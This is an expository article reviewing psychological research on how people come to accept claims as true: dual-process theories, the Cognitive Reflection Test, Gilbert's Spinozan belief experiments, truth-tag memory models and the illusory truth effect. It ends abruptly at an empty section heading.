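# Intuition and Deliberation in Belief: How People Come to Accept or Reject Claims

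## Belief and the two kinds of thinking

Psychologists who study reasoning commonly divide thinking into two kinds. Intuition produces an answer with little effort, as when someone is asked what half of $100 is. Deliberation takes work, as when someone without a calculator has to know and carry out a method for finding a square root. The division is ancient, but its modern form, a family of accounts called dual-process theories, dates from the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers have since applied these theories to logic, moral judgement, medical diagnosis and people's susceptibility to fake news (De Neys, 2023, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*).

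Dual-process theories of belief describe how people decide whether a claim is true. In these theories, people first judge the claim automatically, and may then deliberate, which can confirm or overturn that judgment. Psychologists dispute almost every step of this account, including whether there are two kinds of thinking at all.

### What it is to believe a claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude people have when they take something to be the case. This is broader than the everyday word, which often signals either doubt ("I believe so") or faith. In this broader sense, people believe that they have heads and that there is a mug on the desk, though they have never weighed either question. Most beliefs stay in memory most of the time, so a man who finds plaid ties hideous still believes they are hideous when he is thinking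 about something else.

Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers and economists put on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open. On the standard view, that person should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the restaurant is open.

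Belief differs from other attitudes to a claim in its effect on action and inference. A person who believes a claim tends to act as if it were true and takes it as given when reasoning about other things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside. It also describes how experimenters can separate a belief from the fact it concerns. They give smokers cigarettes with or without nicotine, then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they don't. In research on this question, believing that they were getting nicotine reduced smokers' cravings more than actually getting it.

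Understanding a claim seems to require less than believing it. One person can doubt that New York City will exist in four hundred years and another can fear that it won't, and both understand the same claim. Whether the mind can take in a claim without at first believing it is an open empirical question. Supposing is different from both understanding and believing. A person who supposes that the train is late works out what would follow if it were, without believing that it is.

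People can also believe a claim without acting on it, or act on it without believing it. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman, a climber may believe from the start that a ladder is stable, yet refuse to rely on it before checking, because a fall would be so harmful. Conversely, a scientist may build years of research on a theory that she does not think is literally true. Philosophers call this decision to rely on a claim "acceptance". In the psychology of belief formation, the word has a more basic meaning. To accept a claim is to represent it as true, often involuntarily, so that it can guide inference and action. Much of what people accept in this sense never becomes a considered belief, one they have reflected on and would endorse if asked to defend it.

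### What defines intuition and deliberation

By the early 2000s there were more than twenty dual-process theories, each with its own labels for the two kinds of thinking and list of differences between them. Evans and Stanovich, who had both built such theories, conceded that the long lists had done harm. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), they tried to defend the distinction by defining it with fewer features.

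Evans and Stanovich define intuition (which they call Type 1 processing) as autonomous processing that makes minimal demands on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a task. Autonomous processing runs whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to, as when someone recognises a familiar face. Deliberation (Type 2) needs working memory and makes possible what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a representation of an imagined situation separate from that of the real one. Without decoupling, a person who supposed that the train was late might end up believing it. Evans and Stanovich treat the other features on the old lists as typical of each type but not part of its definition.

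| | Intuition (Type 1) | Deliberation (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
| Typical accompaniments | Fast, nonconscious, associative, biased, unrelated to cognitive ability | Slow, conscious, rule-based, correct by the usual norms, related to cognitive ability |

The features that usually accompany each kind of thinking are missing often enough to matter. People can deliberate quickly and carelessly when they apply an explicit rule, and both kinds of thinking have conscious and nonconscious aspects. Intuition includes emotional reactions, specialised evolved abilities, implicit learning, and rules practised until they become automatic, so it is not a single mechanism. For this reason, Evans and Stanovich stopped using the popular labels "System 1" and "System 2",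 which suggest two specific systems in the brain.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had criticized the distinction because its features don't always line up. If six such contrasts always did, only two of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations would ever occur, and plainly more do. Evans and Stanovich answer that no theorist they know of claimed perfect alignment, and that a distinction needs only one feature that is necessary and sufficient. Their answer seems logically right, but it creates a problem for experimenters, because the definition now includes working memory and not response time. Experimenters can time a response to the millisecond, but they can only infer how much working memory went into it.

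The same separation means that either kind of thinking can be right or wrong. Evans and Stanovich call the belief that fast thinking is wrong and slow thinking right perhaps the most persistent fallacy about these theories. How well intuition works depends largely on the environment. It does well in what they call a benign environment, where there are useful cues that the person has had long practice with and nobody is manipulating. A hostile environment lacks such cues, or contains people who arrange them for their own advantage, as advertisers and the designers of supermarket floors do. Deliberation can also fail. People who choose the wrong cards in the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, will explain their choice by appealing to the logic of the task, although the evidence suggests that they picked the cards mentioned in the question.

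The fallacy looks like a research finding because psychologists who study bias have deliberately built problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Intuition is bound to look bad on such problems.

### The bat and the ball

In the best known of these problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

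x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10
2x = 0.10
x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The tempting answer, 10 cents, comes from solving 1.00 + x = 1.10, which treats the bat as costing a dollar instead of a dollar more than the ball. A quick check shows that this is wrong, because a 10-cent ball and a $1.00 bat differ by only 90 cents.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, collected evidence that people think of 10 cents first, even when they end up answering 5. Most of the wrong answers were 10 cents. In the margins of the test papers, people had often crossed out 10 cents beside a 5, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered correctly guessed 62 per cent, presumably because the latter had noticed the trap. People also did far better on a problem with the same structure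 but less convenient numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No answer comes to mind immediately, so people compute it (the bagel costs 12 cents). Kahneman and Frederick, in a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, had suggested that $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and that 10 cents is about the right price for a ball.

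Meyer and Frederick returned to the problem in 2023 with 59 studies. According to the psychologist Nick Byrd's summary, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, nearly half of online participants stuck to 10 cents even after the experimenters told them it was wrong. Many could also explain how they had reached that answer, apparently by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. That is a problem for anyone who defines intuition as unconscious. It is less of a problem for Evans and Stanovich, who define it as a process that runs by itself, though even an easy subtraction is not an obvious example of one.

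Frederick combined the bat and ball problem with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people must say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is 5 minutes, and the tempting one is 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people must say when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day 47, and the tempting one is day 24. Of 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, 33 per cent solved none of the problems and 17 per cent solved all three. The share with a perfect score was 48 per cent at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 5 per cent at the University of Toledo.

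Researchers use the score to measure how disposed a person is to question a first answer, but it is a rough measure. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, list the main complaints: scores rise with intelligence and numeracy as well as with reflectiveness, many participants have seen the items before, and a test with only three items has low reliability. Time spent on an item and success at it correlate only modestly (r = 0.18). A correct answer also doesn't show how the person reached it. They may have suppressed the answer of 10 cents and done the algebra, or they may never have been drawn to 10 cents.

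### Three pictures of how the two interact

Evans and Stanovich, like Daniel Kahneman in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, hold that the two kinds of thinking happen in sequence, a view they call "default-interventionist". Intuition produces a default answer, which deliberation may then replace. In their account, everyone starts with 10 cents on the bat-and-ball problem, and the few with enough motivation and ability move on to 5 cents.

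In the parallel model, which the psychologist Steven Sloman proposed in 1996, both kinds of thinking start work on a problem together, and the person settles any conflict between their results. Evans and Stanovich object that intuition would then have to wait for deliberation to finish, and that working memory is too limited to use on every question people meet.

In the hybrid view, the first conflict is between intuitions. Several arise at once and compete, some based on stereotypes or surface features and others on logical or numerical principles the person has absorbed. De Neys, the view's leading advocate, proposes that deliberation begins when this competition leaves the person uncertain enough.

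### How experimenters separate the two

The accounts differ on what people would answer if they could not deliberate. Deliberation takes time and working memory, so experimenters try to test this by restricting one or the other.

A time limit is the simplest restriction. In a standard gamble, a person wins by drawing a red marble from either a small tray with 1 red among 10 or a large tray with 9 red among 100. The small tray offers the better chance, 10 per cent against 9, but the large one can tempt people because it has more red marbles. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* used a jellybean version of this task to check its time limit. When hurried, 33.8 per cent of people chose the larger bowl, against 18.3 per cent of those who had to wait before answering. The comparison does not show how much of the gap arose because hurry worsened choices and how much because delay improved them,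 and even among the hurried, about two thirds chose the smaller bowl.

Cognitive load restricts memory instead of time. Participants answer while remembering something, typically a pattern of dots in a grid. Evans and Stanovich argue that load does more than produce random mistakes, citing research on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. In one set of experiments, 71 per cent of people accepted an invalid argument that ended "some addictive things are not cigarettes", while only 10 per cent accepted an invalid one that ended "some millionaires are not rich people". Experimenters find that under load or time pressure, accuracy falls but belief bias grows, whereas guessing would reduce both.

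The effects are not large. De Neys cites one of the biggest studies of reasoning bias, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which such restrictions lowered accuracy from 62 to 52 per cent across a wide range of classic problems. Deliberation helps, but people still reach most of the correct answers without much of it.

In the two-response design, each person answers the same problem twice, so psychologists can see who changed their mind. Comparisons between groups can't show this. *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) used a typical version with 147 French speakers. Participants first memorised four dots in a 3 × 3 grid. While keeping the pattern in memory, they gave the first answer that came to mind, within three seconds on some of the problems. They then saw the problem again and answered without the memory task or a deadline. Comparing the two answers distinguishes people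 who corrected a wrong intuition from those who were right both times.

Franiatte and colleagues also mixed in control problems whose tempting answer is correct. In one of their trick questions, a park holds 140 adults and children, and there are 100 more adults than children. In the control version, there are 100 adults, so the tempting answer of 40 children is right. People who fail the controls are probably guessing, or did not have time to read. The design also suits claims that have no answer key. In *Reasoning about climate change*, participants rated their agreement with arguments about the climate from 0 to 100, once on impulse and once after reflection.

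None of these methods can prove that a first answer involved no deliberation. Dual-process theorists define deliberation by its use of working memory, but they have never specified how little time or how much load makes it impossible. Experimenters therefore choose limits by convention. *Intuition or Deliberation?*, a study of honesty in adolescents, reports that earlier studies used time limits ranging from 2 to 10 seconds. Its researchers timed people on a spot-the-difference task without a deadline, got an average of about 2.5 seconds, and set the limit at roughly half of that.

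Researchers usually check for hidden deliberation by tightening the restrictions and seeing whether the results change. In the two-response studies of *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, the researchers tightened them from a 6-second limit and a memory load of four crosses in a 3 × 3 grid to a 5.5-second limit and five crosses in a 4 × 4 grid. De Neys reports that such tightening typically leaves results unchanged, which makes hidden deliberation a less likely source of correct first answers. He also grants that a determined critic can always reply that the limit was still too generous. The same objection applies to the early evidence that correct answers need deliberation, which also came from time limits and load.

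## Whether understanding a claim already means accepting it

People usually feel that they can understand a claim before deciding whether to believe it. René Descartes agreed, and in 1644 he counted the power to give or withhold assent among the most obvious things people know about themselves. A generation later Baruch Spinoza disagreed, holding that having an idea in mind already means believing it. Around 1990 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert found a way to test the two views against each other, and psychologists still argue about his results.

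### Two models of belief

In Descartes's model, people understand a claim before they judge it. Someone who hears that soft cheese will lure an armadillo from a thicket first forms the idea without treating it as true or false, then assesses it and accepts or rejects it. Acceptance and rejection are two outcomes of the same step, so they should take equal effort.

On Spinoza's model, understanding a claim includes accepting it. The listener believes the claim, if only for an instant, and assesses it afterwards. If it passes, nothing more has to happen, but if it fails, the listener must go back and mark it as false, which takes extra work. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, call this step "unaccepting" the claim.

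They explain the difference with a library of a few million books, only a few of them fiction. A librarian could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else. She could also tag only the novels, which would save a great deal of work, but a new novel that arrived without a tag would look like non-fiction until somebody read it. The mind as Descartes described it tags both true and false claims, while Spinoza's version tags only the false ones. Psychologists use the term "truth tag" for a marker stored with a remembered claim that records whether the person judged it true or false.

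The two library systems usually give the same answers. Either librarian, asked about *Civilization and Its Discontents*, will say it is non-fiction. The answers differ when *The War of the Worlds* is put on the shelves and the librarian is kept from reading it. A librarian who uses two colours of tag will say she doesn't know yet what it is, while one who tags only fiction will say it is non-fiction because it has no tag. Likewise, the two models of belief predict the same verdict when a person has time to finish thinking, and different verdicts only when that thinking is interrupted. If Spinoza was right, interruption should make people take false claims for true but not true claims for false, whereas if Descartes was right, it should impair judgments of both equally.

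Gilbert also allowed for a hybrid model in which understanding and acceptance are separate steps, as Descartes thought, but acceptance always follows immediately, while rejection comes later and takes effort. Interrupting people can't distinguish this model from Spinoza's, because in both, a person interrupted before rejecting a claim is left believing it. The experiments therefore test whether belief is the default, but provide little evidence about whether believing and understanding are the same mental act.

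Gilbert and colleagues thought that Spinoza's model was less strange than it sounds, because in perception, too, people seem to believe first and question later. A driver who sees a dachshund lying in the road swerves before asking whether it is really there. A motorist in the desert believes there is a patch of oil ahead before recognising it as a mirage. If the ability to understand speech evolved out of perception, people may process the statement that a rhinoceros is charging much as they process the sight of it charging. The analogy has limits, because people have more reason to doubt what others tell them than what they see.

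### The Hopi experiment

In their first study, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 female students at the University of Texas that they would be learning Hopi words. A computer showed 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", each for eight seconds. The Hopi nouns were nonsense, so the students couldn't draw on anything they already knew. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds. On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. The tone was meant to interrupt them as they were taking in the verdict.

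The students then answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by pressing one of four buttons: true, false, no information (for sentences shown without a verdict) or never seen.

| | Uninterrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True items correctly called true | 55% | 58% |
| False items correctly called false | 55% | 35% |
| True items wrongly called false | 22% | 17% |
| False items wrongly called true | 21% | 33% |

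The interruption considerably reduced correct answers for false items but not for true ones, as Spinoza's model predicts. The result rests on little data, however. Gilbert and colleagues excluded two students who had missed a tone, and each of the others saw only two interrupted items of each kind, so each figure in the right-hand column comes from 66 answers. The contrast in correct answers was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the rise in false items called true fell just short of significance (p = 0.067).

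Gilbert and colleagues could rule out the possibility that the tone had stopped students from storing the false sentences and that they tended to guess "true" when they didn't recognise something. Students mistook interrupted items for never-seen ones about as often as they did uninterrupted ones (9 per cent against 8). When they claimed to remember a sentence that had never appeared, they called it false more often than true (8 per cent against 3).

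Students may also have remembered the sentence, forgotten the verdict, and guessed "true". Gilbert and colleagues replied that people hesitate when they are unsure, and that these students did not. They took 3.4 seconds on average to call an interrupted false item true, and 4.0 seconds to make the same mistake about an uninterrupted one. This reply is weaker, because people can guess quickly. The choice of buttons also encouraged guessing, because there was no button for students who knew that a verdict had appeared but not which one.

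Gilbert and colleagues ran two more studies to see how far the default extends. In one, 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was real or faked. Interruption again had little effect on correct answers about genuine smiles (60 per cent without it, 65 with it) but cut correct answers about fake ones from 65 to 35 per cent. Whether the women learned that a smile was fake before or after seeing it made no detectable difference. The researchers concluded that people can't prepare themselves to represent something as false from the start. With usable data from 18 participants and a single interrupted face in each condition, though, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

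In the other study, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged statements about it. They had speed-read some of these statements about ten seconds earlier, with instructions only to read them. Having read a statement raised their accuracy from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent on true statements but lowered it from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent on false ones. When they had judged the statement the first time instead of just reading it, their accuracy on false statements improved. Merely reading a false statement seems to have made the students more likely to judge it true later. They may have represented the statement as true when they read it, as Spinoza's model implies. Familiarity could also explain the result, since repetition makes claims seem truer in many other experiments.

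### False evidence and prison sentences

Someone can give a wrong answer in a vocabulary test without holding much of a belief about twyrins, so Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, tested whether false statements affected decisions. Participants played a trial judge and read aloud two crime reports that crawled across a screen. Statements in black were true and statements in red were false. In one report the false statements made the crime look worse, and in the other they made it look more excusable. Half the participants also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended a prison term of 0 to 20 years.

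The essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the average sentences.

| | False statements made the crime worse | False statements excused it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |
| Reading and watching for digits | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |

People who were free to concentrate largely disregarded the false statements, which were printed in red. Distracted people added years to a prison sentence because of statements they knew, or could have known, were false. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a college student after reading false statements about him. These results suggest that people accepted the false statements, though not necessarily that they believed them after reflection.

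Participants searched for digits only while the false statements were on screen, so the experiment could not show whether distraction would have harmed memory for true statements equally. This makes it a weaker test of which model is right. In one of the 1993 experiments, distraction also made people more likely to forget that they had seen the false statements at all, which is a broader effect than Spinoza's model implies.

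### Implausible claims

The Hopi sentences were useful because nobody could have an opinion about them. Most claims people meet outside a laboratory, even new ones, differ in how believable they seem from the start. If understanding a claim means accepting it, its plausibility should make no difference at first, because people can judge plausibility only after they have understood the claim.

Vorms, Harris, Topf and Hahn (2022), in *Plausibility Matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible claims. The lean towards "true" did not hold for the implausible claims, which people tended to treat as false when interrupted. A defender of Spinoza could reply that people briefly accept even an absurd claim, but reject it so easily that the tone comes too late to stop them. That may be right, but the defender would then have to give up the claim Gilbert tested, that rejection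 is slow and laborious enough to interrupt.

The Hopi sentences are also odd because learning that a monishna is a star teaches a person a word, while learning that it is not a star teaches almost nothing. A sensible student might therefore not try to remember the false items. For a claim such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a verdict of "false" is as useful as a verdict of "true" would be. According to *Remembering the Truth or Falsity of Advertising Claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024), a 2019 study by Nadarevic and Erdfelder supported this explanation. People remembered the verdicts "true" and "false" equally well for trivia, but remembered "true" better for Hopi sentences.

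### Telling memory from guessing

Nadarevic and Bell then tested the truth tags directly. If people tag only falsehoods, they should store a claim they were told is true in the same way as a claim that nobody checked, and so remember the label "true" worse than the label "false". If people tag both truths and falsehoods, they should remember the two labels equally well.

The 208 participants read 60 advertising claims about invented brands, such as a jam made of fruit cooked without additives. A green badge marked a claim as true, a red badge marked it as false, and 12 claims had no badge because nobody had checked them. One group saw 36 true claims and 12 false ones, and the other group saw the reverse. Participants later saw these claims mixed with 30 new ones. They had to pick out the old ones and recall the badge on each.

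A correct answer in such a test can come from memory or from luck. Nadarevic and Bell separated the two with a processing tree, a model that traces every route by which a person could arrive at an answer and gives each fork a probability. For a claim with a green badge, the probability of answering "old, and true" is

P = D × [d + (1 − d) × a₁ × a₂] + (1 − D) × b × g₁ × g₂

The first term of the formula covers people who recognise the claim. They either remember the badge, or they forget it and guess that there was one and that it was green. The second term covers people who don't recognise the claim but reach the right answer entirely by guessing.

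| Symbol | Probability of | Mostly true claims | Mostly false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | recognising the claim | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| d | remembering its "true" badge | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| a₁ | guessing that a recognised claim had a badge | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| a₂ | guessing that this badge meant "true" | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| b | guessing that an unrecognised claim is old | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| g₁ | guessing that it had a badge | 0.76 | 0.77 |
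| g₂ | guessing that this badge meant "true" | 0.73 | 0.28 |

For the group that saw mostly true claims, this gives

P = 0.53 × [0.62 + 0.38 × 0.57 × 0.66] + 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.76 × 0.73
P = 0.404 + 0.065 = 0.47

Such a person answers correctly 47 per cent of the time. Remembering both the claim and the badge accounts for 33 percentage points of this (0.53 × 0.62), and guessing accounts for the other 14. For the group that saw mostly false claims, memory accounts for about 34 points and guessing for only 7.

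Guessing distorts the results more when people get a claim wrong. The same tree gives the rate at which people mistake a false claim for a true one, using their memory for false claims (D = 0.64 and d = 0.66 in the mostly true group, D = 0.47 and d = 0.57 in the other).

| | False claims called true | True claims called false |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly true claims | 13% | 6% |
| Mostly false claims | 7% | 19% |

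The two groups differed in what people guessed when they had forgotten a badge. Their memory for the badges was much the same. People remembered "true" and "false" with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.66 in one group, and 0.61 and 0.57 in the other, and neither gap was statistically significant. The difference in guessing explains why the top row, on its own, looks like Spinoza's default to belief, with people mistaking false claims for true ones twice as often as the reverse, while the bottom row looks like a default to disbelief.

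Guessing can also make an interruption appear to harm memory for false claims more than for true ones. In a simple model, a person recognises every claim, remembers its label with probability d, and otherwise guesses "true" with probability g. Accuracy is then d + (1 − d)g for true claims and d + (1 − d)(1 − g) for false ones. If a distraction lowers d by 0.3 for both kinds of claim, accuracy falls by 0.3 × (1 − g) for true claims and by 0.3 × g for false ones. With g at 0.66, those losses are about 10 and 20 percentage points. Gilbert's students lost 20 points on false items and none on true ones. Guessing at this rate would explain about half of that contrast, and with only 66 answers in each interrupted condition, the rest could be chance.

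Nadarevic and Bell also found that people remembered the absence of a badge much less well (0.26 and 0.36) than they remembered a green badge. Under the one-colour system, people should find it hard to tell a claim marked true from one that nobody checked. The finding counts against that system, as do most earlier experiments that corrected for guessing. The study was large enough to detect a gap of 0.15 between memory for the two labels, but it could have missed a smaller one.

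However, Nadarevic and Bell's participants read without distraction and took the memory test some minutes later. Gilbert and colleagues claimed only that people must believe what they understand "for an instant". Someone could believe a claim for an instant, reject it, and then store a "false" tag. The experiment undermines Gilbert's account of how memory marks claims as true or false, but it can't show what happens at the moment someone understands a claim.

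### Replies on Spinoza's behalf

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends the full Spinozan claim in *Thinking Is Believing* (2014). He argues that people believe every proposition that comes to mind, including those they only imagine. In his view, acceptance is passive and outside their control, while rejection takes effort. He treats a belief as a state that shapes inference and behaviour, often without the person's knowledge. People can therefore believe a claim that they feel they are only considering and would not sincerely avow. They can also hold beliefs that contradict each other.

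One argument for the theory is that it would explain a range of findings. Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that people asked to find out whether a woman is an extrovert tend to ask questions that presuppose she is. This makes sense if they can't consider the possibility without half believing it. Mandelbaum adds similar findings, including beliefs that persist after a debriefing in which the experimenter reveals that the evidence was invented. But each of these findings has other explanations. A person may look for confirming evidence because a question suggests what to look for. And if sincerely denying a claim isn't evidence that a person doesn't believe it, the theory needs some other test that it could fail, which Gilbert's experiments with interruptions were supposed to provide.

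Later experiments on crime reports support the Spinozans more strongly in one respect and less strongly in another. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, had French-speaking students in Brussels listen to two reports in which one speaker made true statements and another, of the opposite sex, made false ones. Half of the students also counted every form of the verb *avoir*. Students judged a perpetrator more harshly, by about half a standard deviation, when the false statements made his crime look worse, whether or not they had been counting verbs. They also misremembered false statements as true more often than true statements as false.

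This tendency, called the truth bias, can therefore be strong in people who are free to concentrate, which makes it a bigger practical problem than Gilbert's results implied. It also fits poorly with Gilbert's theory, under which undistracted people should have unaccepted the false statements and distraction should have strengthened the bias. A second experiment with 43 students closely copied the 1993 procedure, with coloured text and a search for the digit 5, and distraction again had no detectable effect on the truth bias. The distracted students got only about 18 per cent of the digit trials right, so some may have neglected that task, although it did impair their memory overall.

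Pantazi and colleagues conclude that the bias arises after understanding, when people remember what a statement said but not that it was false. Their last experiment supports this. When they presented true and false statements one at a time, each with its label underneath, people no longer mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse. This fits Nadarevic and Bell's result, which also came from separate claims. In a story, each statement becomes part of a picture of what happened, and people may remember the picture but forget where each part came from.

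Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people from the influence of false evidence. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is Justice Blind or Myopic?*, repeated the procedure with student mock jurors and professional judges. The false evidence influenced the judgments and memories of both groups. Judges often have to set aside evidence they have heard, so if practice could make people immune, the judges should have been. The task may have been unfairly hard, though, because the false statements named the defendant and the victim even though the researchers told participants that these statements came from unrelated cases.

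In *Processing of Veracity Cues*, Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025) studied descriptions of everyday scenes, such as friends having dinner, in which the colour of each sentence marked it as true or false. The 248 people in their memory test remembered the label "true" far better than the label "false", and they mistook false sentences for true more often than true sentences for false. When they took a false sentence for true, they were about as confident as when they were right. But 30 of the 40 sentences in each scene were marked true. Nadarevic and Bell's mostly true group saw the same three-to-one ratio, and people in that group guessed "true" at least about two thirds of the time. Antes and colleagues did not separate guesses from memory, so a tendency to guess "true" could have produced much of their result.

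Antes and colleagues also varied how easy the colours were to tell apart. If rejection is the demanding step, similar colours should have hurt memory for the false sentences in particular. Similar colours made people somewhat worse at remembering both true and false sentences, but no more likely to confuse the two. They conclude that neither Descartes's model nor Spinoza's fully fits their findings.

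### A lean towards "true"

People tend to treat a statement as true when they lose track of whether it was true or never found out, and they can do so confidently and in important decisions. The evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that people automatically accept everything they understand.

The tendency to judge claims true depends on circumstances, unlike a fixed default. It fades or reverses when a claim is implausible, and it reverses when people have learned that most of what they are reading is false. Street and Kingstone found that it disappeared when people could answer that they were unsure. Under their "informed Cartesian" account, people can understand a claim without believing it, and when they have to commit themselves without knowing, they rely on cues from the situation. Most of what people hear in ordinary conversation is true, so guessing "true" is usually right.

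Pantazi and colleagues still found a truth bias when a report contained equal numbers of true and false statements, so guessing does not fully explain the bias. Something about a coherent story makes it easy to forget which statements were labeled false. But forgetting the labels gives no reason to think that people believed the false statements when they first heard them.

It remains possible that people accept every claim for a fraction of a second before they start checking it. Memory tests can't settle this, because they come too late. Faster measures suggest that checking starts very early. People are slower to give a positive response in an unrelated task just after reading a statement they know is false, as if they had already begun to reject the statement.

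## How familiarity, fluency and prior knowledge make a claim seem true

Someone who reads that octopuses have three hearts will probably lean immediately towards believing or doubting it. Four things shape this first judgment: whether the person has come across the claim before, how easily they can take it in, whether it fits what they know, and who is making it.

### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate the truth of 60 plausible statements about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects. Few college students would have known whether the statements were true. People gave their ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared in every session. Ratings of these repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same.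 Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. They have since found it with rumours, opinions, product claims and health information, and in young children as well as adults, according to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (2026).

Repetition has a small but reliable effect on how true a statement seems. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, one person's average rating of repeated statements would be higher than another person's average rating of new ones about 60 per cent of the time. The estimate allows for the likelihood that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.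 Many papers omitted statistics needed for the calculation, and different ways of filling the gaps give estimates from 0.35 to 0.44.

Repetition can raise raw truth ratings only slightly. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (2026) tested 296 people and found that repetition raised the average rating from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia and from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy statements. The researchers had predicted equal effects and took the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.061) as confirmation. This only weakly supports equality, since the effect on trivia was nearly twice as large.

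Ye and colleagues' averages, in standard deviations, show that the effect of repeating a claim depends a lot on how people treated it when they first encountered it.

| At first reading | Later effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| People only read or listened | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| People judged whether the claim was true | 0.10 |
| Nothing indicated whether the claim was true | 0.43 |
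| Something marked it as true | 0.70 |
| Something marked it as false | −0.18 |

Judging whether a claim is true when they first see it probably makes people use what they know, so they rely less on familiarity later. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found that repetition did not raise belief in advertising claims when people had focused on accuracy while processing them (*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*). Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which this protection disappeared after about two days, so it may not last.

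In the meta-analysis, general warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference to the illusory truth effect. But Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, list awareness of the effect among the things that reduce it. These findings are compatible because a general warning gives people no reason to be more suspicious of statements that feel familiar.

Time pressure does not seem to matter much either. The effect of repetition was about the same when people had five seconds or less to judge each statement (0.42) as when they could take as long as they liked (0.37). Repetition evidently influences people's first judgment, and extra time alone does not lead them to correct for it.

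### Ease of processing

The leading explanation is fluency, the ease with which a claim is read, understood or recalled. A repeated statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth without noticing that repetition caused it.

If this is right, anything that makes a statement easier to process should make it seem truer, even on a first reading. Reber and Schwarz tested this in 1999 by printing statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones. The colour affected only how easily people could see the words, which psychologists call perceptual fluency. *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media* (2026) describes similar evidence for conceptual fluency, which is how easily people grasp a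 meaning.

Ease of processing does not always make a claim seem true. Ye and colleagues describe research in which people learned to associate easy processing with false statements, and repetition then made statements seem less true instead of more. People apparently interpret ease based on experience, and in most people's experience, claims that are easy to process have tended to be true.

*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) uses a diffusion model of response times to break the effect down further. The model assumes that a person accumulates evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, here "true" or "false". Repetition could shorten reading time, start the person closer to "true", or make evidence for "true" accumulate faster. In one experiment, 81 people read questions, some of which they had seen before, and judged a one-word answer to each. They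 read repeated questions faster and leaned towards "true" when judging the answers. Evidence accumulated faster only when the researchers included the time spent reading the question. The researchers conclude that all three changes contribute, which would explain why a single notion of "ease" has been hard to define.

A rival account, the referential theory, holds that a claim seems true when it activates many related ideas in memory and those ideas fit together. Repetition strengthens the links between them. Fluency can still play a part, since a well-connected claim is also easier to process. But the theory explains better than fluency alone why repeating the same words in a statement with an inconsistent meaning does not have the same effect. The words would be familiar, but the ideas they activate would conflict.

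### Familiarity without the source

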